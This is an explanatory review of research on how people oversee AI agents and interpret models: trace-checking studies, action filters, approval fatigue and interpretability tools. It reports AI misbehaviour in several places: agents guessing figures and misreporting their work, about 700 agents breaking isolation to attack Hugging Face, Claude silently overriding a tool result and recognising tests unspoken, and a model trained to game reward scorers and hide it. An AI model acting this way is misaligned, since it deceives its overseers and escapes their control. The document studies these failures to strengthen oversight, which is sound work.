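*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. It proposes "jaggedness profiles" to measure this unevenness and show where a model is strong and weak.

A more developed method is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes as a way to predict and explain performance on new tasks. It scores tasks and models on the same 18 scales. These include attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that the researchers built the system from 16,000 examples in 20 benchmarks. For each scale,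 they measure how a model's success rate falls as tasks demand more of that ability. To predict whether the model can do a new task, they score the task on all 18 scales and compare its scores with the model's.

This approach fits the bookkeeper's problem better than a ranking does, because the prediction depends on the task. But the published tests measure how well software predicts a model's success, not how well a person does after reading the profile. Most people can't compare eighteen scores in their heads, and the bookkeeper may not know how much attention or reasoning an invoice requires. A tool could instead rate the demands of a sample of invoices and estimate how many the agent would get right, though people might not use that estimate well.

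### Summaries that researchers have tested on users

A stated accuracy figure is the simplest summary of capability. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* cites work from 2019 showing that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe for themselves affect their trust in it. But the figure doesn't show which answers will be wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time may make its mistakes at random or make nearly all of them on one kind of input.

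There is better evidence for describing an AI system's particular strengths and weaknesses. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of how an AI system performed on specific kinds of cases. The 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images and birds. The study found that such descriptions can improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's mistakes and rely on it where it is more accurate. A similar note for the bookkeeper might read "often misreads handwritten amounts". This is short, uses a familiar concept and indicates which invoices to check. However, somebody has to discover the weakness first, and a developer who tested only typed invoices would miss it.

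System cards, overall rankings and ability profiles don't appear to have been tested in a comparable way. Researchers could do this by giving each group of users a different summary of the same model, then asking them to predict which of a set of new tasks the model would get right.

The bookkeeper can avoid the problem of an unrepresentative benchmark by testing the agent on a sample of the firm's own invoices. The sample has to be fairly large. Even if the agent gets all of 50 randomly chosen invoices right, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the version tested. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, it was directing readers of that model's page to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was 59%.

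## Can people follow what AI agents do from traces and summaries?

When an agent finishes a job, its user can look at the result, a summary of the work, and the trace. In the few experiments on how well people check agents this way, participants missed many mistakes, often while confident that the work was right. Better displays have helped people find information in a trace faster, but there is little evidence that these displays help them judge the result. When dozens of agents work at once, nobody has time to read all the traces, so people depend on software to choose what they see.

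### The price of an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, every action with a reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents.

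In one study, participants gave an AI agent three jobs at the same time. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, in six cases because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct figure.

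An estimate like this takes up very little of a long trace, but the final answer depends on it. If the agent does the rest of the arithmetic correctly but guesses $5 too much for one child's ticket, four visits appear to cost $20 more than they do, and the passes look like a better deal than they are.

The agent made other assumptions that the researchers did not count as errors. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents have their own prices. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On a children's museum's website, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The museum listed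 all its prices on one page, while the aquarium made residents tick a box, so the layout of each website seems to have determined what the agent assumed.

Participants did better at ordering a pizza, where one of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket held only two. Five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the right section.

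These figures measure the person and the agent together, since participants could change the plan or take over the browser. Participants also had three jobs to watch. Some suspected a problem but didn't act on it, including one who said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

### When the process looks reasonable

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays and built examples by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used the displays to judge whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct.

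| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | The answer and reasons for it, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the third column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier to check.

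Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." For the aquarium question, a flowchart might show the agent looking up the adult and youth prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of the passes. That is a good plan, but the chart could look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

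A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, about a third of its jobs will contain a mistake, even if every plan is sound. Several participants also accepted wrong answers because the display offered a source for everything they thought to check. One pointed out that citations lead readers to the sources the agent used, when other websites might give a different answer.

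However, people used the process to catch mistakes. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. People who used the specification opened the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the checklist confusing without the steps behind it. Participants did like the list of assumptions, and one valued the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find.

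The researchers therefore combined the specification with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement as met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross). Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

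They made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary interface and 37 with the new one, which is no meaningful difference. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. Participants who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one (g = −0.65). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. When participants missed a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

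Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Software that produced the checklist automatically could add more mistakes. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The new interface might have had more effect if participants had been unable to use the web, since many redid the task themselves.

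### Finding facts in a trace

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer improvement, but its participants had an easier task. The AgentGUI tool shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking on a desk opens a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline, its files and the commands it ran. Eight people used the tool for one trace and the agent's standard dashboard for another. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as how long the agent spent on each part of the job and which files it produced.

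People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the standard dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. The dashboard's average would have been about 84% without one participant who scored 50%. The quiz told people where to look for the relevant information.

Nobody in this study had to decide whether the agent had done its job well. For the aquarium task, a question like those in the study might be "What youth price did the agent use?", and AgentGUI would probably help someone answer it quickly. But the person checking the savings has to think of that question and then find out whether the price was real.

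### Checks that miss the mistake

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking carefully. One described checking closely at first and becoming "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Some skipped careful checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others realised they had done so only when something went wrong, as when one discovered that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist.

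People can't describe lapses they never discovered, so Dissanayake and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two, it had a defect that the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

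In one task, an agent had to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error. A better test is to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got in each case.

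| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the experiment required, so most failures did not come from skipping the review. The checks often could not have exposed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake by adding up the agent's ledger again, because the total would be right even if the agent had entered a payment against the wrong supplier.

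Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents was not clearly associated with fixing the defects.

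After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions were wrong. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

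### Forty agents at once

The participants in these studies had at most a few jobs to check. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm runs 40 agents, each performing 30 actions an hour, such as opening an invoice or changing an entry. If reviewing an action takes 20 seconds, one person would need 6.7 hours to review the 1,200 actions the agents perform each hour, so the firm would need seven people to keep up.

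The firm could use a filter, software that examines every action and sends only the suspicious ones to a person. If 1% of the actions are bad, and the filter catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, an average hour looks like this:

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 12 | 1,188 | 1,200 |
| Flagged | 10.8 | 59.4 | 70.2 |

The reviewer now has about 70 actions to check, which takes 23 minutes at the same speed. But only 15% of them are bad. In general, the share of flagged actions that are bad is

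pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of all actions that are bad, r is the share of bad actions that the filter catches, and f is the share of good actions that it flags by mistake.

Catching every bad action would raise the share of flagged actions that are bad only from 15% to 17%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to almost half. The share also falls as the agents improve and bad actions become rarer. If only one action in a thousand were bad, fewer than 2% of the flagged actions would be, and the reviewer could check 50 of them without finding anything wrong. Under Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account of checking, the reviewer would then have little reason to look closely.

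The filter flags about 11 of the 12 bad actions, but the reviewer still has to recognise them. If the reviewer recognises half, which is close to the share of wrong answers that participants caught in the last Microsoft study, more than half of the bad actions get through. The share recognised may be lower for some kinds of mistake. An estimated ticket price can look harmless on its own, and 20 seconds is too short to find out where it came from.

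People who review AI agents' work may have too much to check, as security teams already do. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that analysts who watch for computer intrusions receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Reviewing an agent's work can also require expert knowledge. If a filter flags a bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a client.

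Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to risk, checking an agent that assesses loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. Companies can also save money by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on whatever the first check flags. Anthropic used this approach to cut the extra computing needed for one set of filters from 23% to about 1%.

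Some people argue that developers should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures someone has predicted. But a restriction can still make a lot of checking unnecessary. If the bookkeeper's agents have no access to the firm's bank account, nobody has to check whether they paid the wrong supplier.

### Approval fatigue

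Many agents ask for permission before they take a risky action. This gives people a chance to stop mistakes, but also a lot of prompts to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

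Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic filter called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the filter missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic did not report how often the filter blocked safe commands in the experiment. Even so, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and approving each step protected them much less than it appeared to.

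Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans the coding agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because they read plans more carefully, but plans may also need changes more often. A reviewer who approves a good plan can still miss a mistake in how the agent carries it out, as the Microsoft participants did.

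Auto mode now lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Losing the skill to check

Fatigue can pass after a break, but people may also lose the knowledge they need to check an agent's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. As machines take over routine work, their operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in for unusual cases, which they are least prepared to handle.

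Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A bookkeeper who no longer matches invoices may gradually forget what a suspicious one looks like, and a trainee who has never matched them may never learn. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce more output like that and make mistakes even harder to notice.

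The evidence for this loss of skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer detection of mistakes, along with reports from software developers who struggle to stay engaged. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". In their experiment, better programmers fixed more silent defects, which supports the idea that reviewers need skill. But the experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether using agents had weakened anyone's skill.

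Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent carries out a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They accept that better displays would help, but argue that no display can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

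They recommend that organisations give reviewers regular breaks, rotate them between tasks, and have them do some of the work without AI. Reviewers could also write down their own decision before they see the agent's, or examine a batch of related changes together instead of approving them one at a time. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approving the work.

They also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If the bookkeeper catches 13 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that they catch 65% of similar real ones. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 43% to 82%, but the estimate is still better evidence than the bookkeeper's own confidence. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all wrong totals, they reveal little about whether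 the bookkeeper would notice a wrong supplier. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the review.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

Developers and researchers often need to find patterns across many transcripts, the full records of agents' runs. According to *Introducing Docent*, a test with 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Someone looking for a few faulty tasks may decide that reading the 1,000 transcripts isn't worth the effort.

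*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for analysing agent transcripts from the research organisation Transluce. Docent uses language models to summarise transcripts, group similar ones, and search them in response to a user's question. The user can test an explanation of an agent's behaviour by changing something in a past run and restarting the agent from that point. For example, if an agent seems to have failed because a file was missing, the user can supply the file and see whether the agent succeeds.

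Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, does something similar with people's conversations with Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and a description. Analysts can study the groups without reading individual conversations, which helps protect users' privacy.

For the bookkeeper, such a tool might sort 1,000 finished jobs into those where the agent matched invoices by number, matched them by amount, or guessed at an illegible figure. The bookkeeper can read three descriptions and a few examples from each group in minutes. But if the summaries describe only the type of invoice, the guesses will be scattered across all the groups. The bookkeeper could find them by searching for "illegible" if they think to try that word and the agent recorded the problem.

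METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how investigators used AI to examine a much larger record. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

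They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, at about three quarters of a word per token, one person reading nonstop at 233 words a minute would need about eight years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of this reading to other AI agents, which often managed large teams of further agents. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. The investigators also traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, which helped establish the order of events. The inquiry used roughly $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI.

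The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages at 400 words a page, or about 29 hours of reading. Their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the reports against the original passages, but those passages made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, so the investigators had to accept much of the analysis without confirming it.

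Some of that analysis was wrong, as AI-written summaries often are. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigators could not have finished the inquiry in the time available without AI.

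They could check more directly whether important transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. If one message in 10,000 contains something important, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including it.

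## Can a model's internal workings be put into words people can read?

A trace records what an agent wrote and did, but it leaves out much of what the model computed. Researchers with access to the model can copy all of its activations as it runs, but the copy consists of numbers. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 activations per layer produces 300,000 of them for every token it processes. Researchers can now turn some of these numbers into readable text, though the text may be false, and a complete account would be far too long for anyone to read.

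### Why one activation means so little

The obvious way to read a network is to take one neuron, a unit that produces a single activation, and find out which inputs make it active. For years this looked hopeless, because many neurons were active on apparently unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. It can do this if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, relied on both ideas. A made-up network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work:

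| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1 | 0 |
| Texas | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean Texas or poetry, but the activations of both neurons together identify the concept. The scheme fails if a text involves all three concepts equally, because their activations then add up to zero. It therefore suits a network in which only a few concepts are active at once.

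A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a large collection of recorded activations. It approximates each set of activations, x, as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a direction and each f is the strength with which that direction is present. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is a candidate feature. A researcher or a language model reads the passages in which it was most active and gives it a label, such as "overdue payments".

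The approximation leaves out part of the original activations, and the label is a guess about what the passages have in common. Good overall scores are weak evidence that the features reflect anything the network learned, because sparse autoencoders can score about as well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, add those links. One example traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

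The researchers first trained a large set of features to imitate the work of the model's neurons. They then ran the prompt and drew a graph with a node for every active feature, every token in the prompt and every likely answer. The strength of the arrow between two nodes is

(activity of the source) × (weight of the connection),

and the arrows into a node add up to its total input.

Even this short prompt produces a graph with thousands of nodes. Pruning removes those with little influence on the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for saying "Austin" receives 10 units of input. Features for Texas provide 4 units, features for naming a capital provide 3, and features for Dallas provide 1 directly. The other 2 units come from several hundred minor features. A rule that keeps 80% of the influence can drop all the minor features.

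A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a researcher merges similar ones into groups and labels them. The Dallas graph then has about six groups: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Arrows run from "Dallas" and "state" to "Texas", then from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin". Haiku apparently identified the state as a step towards the answer, although it never wrote the word "Texas".

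The researchers checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding the corresponding California features. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the diagram alone, because the researchers predicted how a specific change would affect the model's behaviour.

The diagram still leaves out a lot of what the model did:

| Step | What remains | What is lost |
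|---|---|---|
| Replace the neurons with features | A graph of thousands of nodes | Computation that the features fail to imitate |
| Hold the attention pattern fixed | Simple arrows that add up | Why the model drew on one earlier word and not another |
| Prune | Hundreds of nodes | Many small influences that may matter together |
| Group and label | About six named boxes | Differences between the features in a box |

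An experienced analyst needs about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt, and each graph covers one token of output. At the speed assumed earlier, the bookkeeper's agent could write about 144,000 words in an hour. If every word needed its own graph, explaining that hour's output would take one analyst 144 years of full-time work. Some of that time would be wasted, since Anthropic's researchers found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

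### Automatic labels

Analysts spend much of the two hours deciding which features belong together and what to call them. Probe prompting automates this by running the model on a series of short related texts and recording where each feature is active. A feature that is active on the word "Texas" in many different sentences goes into a group for Texas. One that is active just before the model names a city goes into a group for saying that city. The rules are explicit, so an analyst can see why a feature is in its group. However, the original test covered only five prompts.

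In a 2026 study, a language model did the grouping instead. Its groups recovered the intermediate step, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, in 97 of 100 prompts. This suggests that software could do most of the grouping for questions of this kind. The result is weaker evidence about prompts whose intermediate step nobody knows beforehand, which are the ones that most need explaining. A language model trained on text that says Dallas is in Texas could also write a sensible label with little help from the graph.

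Labels are also less accurate when one neuron or feature has several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a separate description for each group. A neuron that is active on both riverbanks and savings banks would get two precise labels instead of a vague one about banks, though this makes the list of labels longer.

### One model describes, another rebuilds

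Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to skip features and graphs altogether. Their system, which they developed at Anthropic, has two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a set of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average error

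‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the original set of activations, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reasoning is that text which allows another model to rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them.

In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. After this stage, the rebuilt activations captured 30–40% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect copy. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

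The resulting text has helped Anthropic find the causes of odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The verbaliser's text referred to the user as Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in its original language.

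In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The text suggested that Claude had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this. A bookkeeper reading the trace would see a tool call followed by an answer and could easily assume the answer came from the tool.

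Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without writing this down. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the text for any token described the situation as a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 sets of test questions. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. By comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

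Checking 50 tokens in each response makes false alarms more likely. If the text for each token had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged by accident. However, the measure generally changed as expected when the researchers made test questions more realistic or altered Claude's activations to strengthen or weaken the idea of a test. They treat it as a way to compare conditions, not as an estimate of how often Claude believes it is being tested.

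### Finding a planted motive

In a more demanding trial in the same paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to question a model and find the root cause of its behaviour. Researchers had previously trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents in its training data describing a nonexistent research paper, and further training taught it to hide what it was doing.

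Agents with the verbaliser sometimes found the cause without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The verbaliser also improved results for agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the part containing the invented documents, because those agents found the documents almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual habits, like chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that linked those habits.

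This is good evidence that the text can help an investigator, though it comes from one model with one planted motive. The verbaliser did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. The result also depended on where in the network the researchers looked. A verbaliser trained just before the network's midpoint produced text about the scoring software, but one trained two thirds of the way through it did not.

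The text also contains many false statements about the passage the model is reading. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about details. A verbaliser might correctly describe a passage as Korean history but name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the text for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes.

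An investigator can check a claim about the passage by reading the passage. Claims about what the model was computing are harder to check, and the error rates don't cover them. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. The activations may also contain information that no verbaliser can put into words.

The length of the explanations is another obstacle. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000. At 233 words a minute, a person could read a 10,000-token transcript in about half an hour but would need about 268 hours to read the explanations. An investigator therefore has to choose a few passages or use another AI system to search the text.

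### Why good reconstruction can come with false text

The training error measures whether the reconstructor can use the text, not whether the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "wheat" when the activations concern Dallas, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "wheat" as Dallas. The reconstruction can be excellent although every explanation is wrong. In general, if π is a consistent way of swapping one statement for another, and π⁻¹ reverses it, then

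R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

A pair of models that uses the swapped statements has exactly the same error as a pair that uses the originals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French. None of these changes made the reconstruction much worse, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on unusual wording or punctuation. But these tests would not expose the code in the "wheat" example, because the French translation would still be about wheat.

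Other researchers later tested this problem on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one system in the usual way and began another's training with false descriptions. For instance, a passage about a Latin American textile workshop came with the statement that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude then judged how many of each system's claims were true of the passage.

| | Usual descriptions | False descriptions |
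|---|---|---|
| Variance captured before further training | 61% | 33% |
| Variance captured afterwards | 70% | 68% |
| True claims before further training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. The usual system's descriptions also became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. In a separate run, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description. Training removed it within 100 rounds, presumably because a sentence that appears in every description carries no information about the activations. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it can keep false text that does.

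One likely reason is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A system trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage captured 67% of the variance, nearly as much as the full version. If this explanation is right, the paragraphs an investigator most wants to read may contribute little to the score.

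These experiments used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used in its own run on that model. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over. But it captured less of the variance, about 61%, which is further evidence that the reconstruction score doesn't measure truth.

A better test is to edit the text and see how the model's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about grabbing a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit before Claude began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, edited related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn the edited text into a change in Claude's activations. With a strong enough change, the new line typically ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method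 worked only about half the time and some lines were odd. Like the switch from Texas to California, this tests a particular claim against the model's behaviour, and each claim needs a separate experiment.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Features and verbalisers both put another trained system between the researcher and the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata dated 15 October 2026, argues that this may often be unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The essay presents the opposite view as a working hypothesis.

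The most famous mixed neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects a V shape. It is also active on fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activity. Other neurons seem to acquire related meanings as training continues. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings could easily conclude that the neuron combined unrelated things.

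Each neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is also weakly active on other voyages and steam engines.

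In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from better tools, though the standard for a single meaning may also have loosened.

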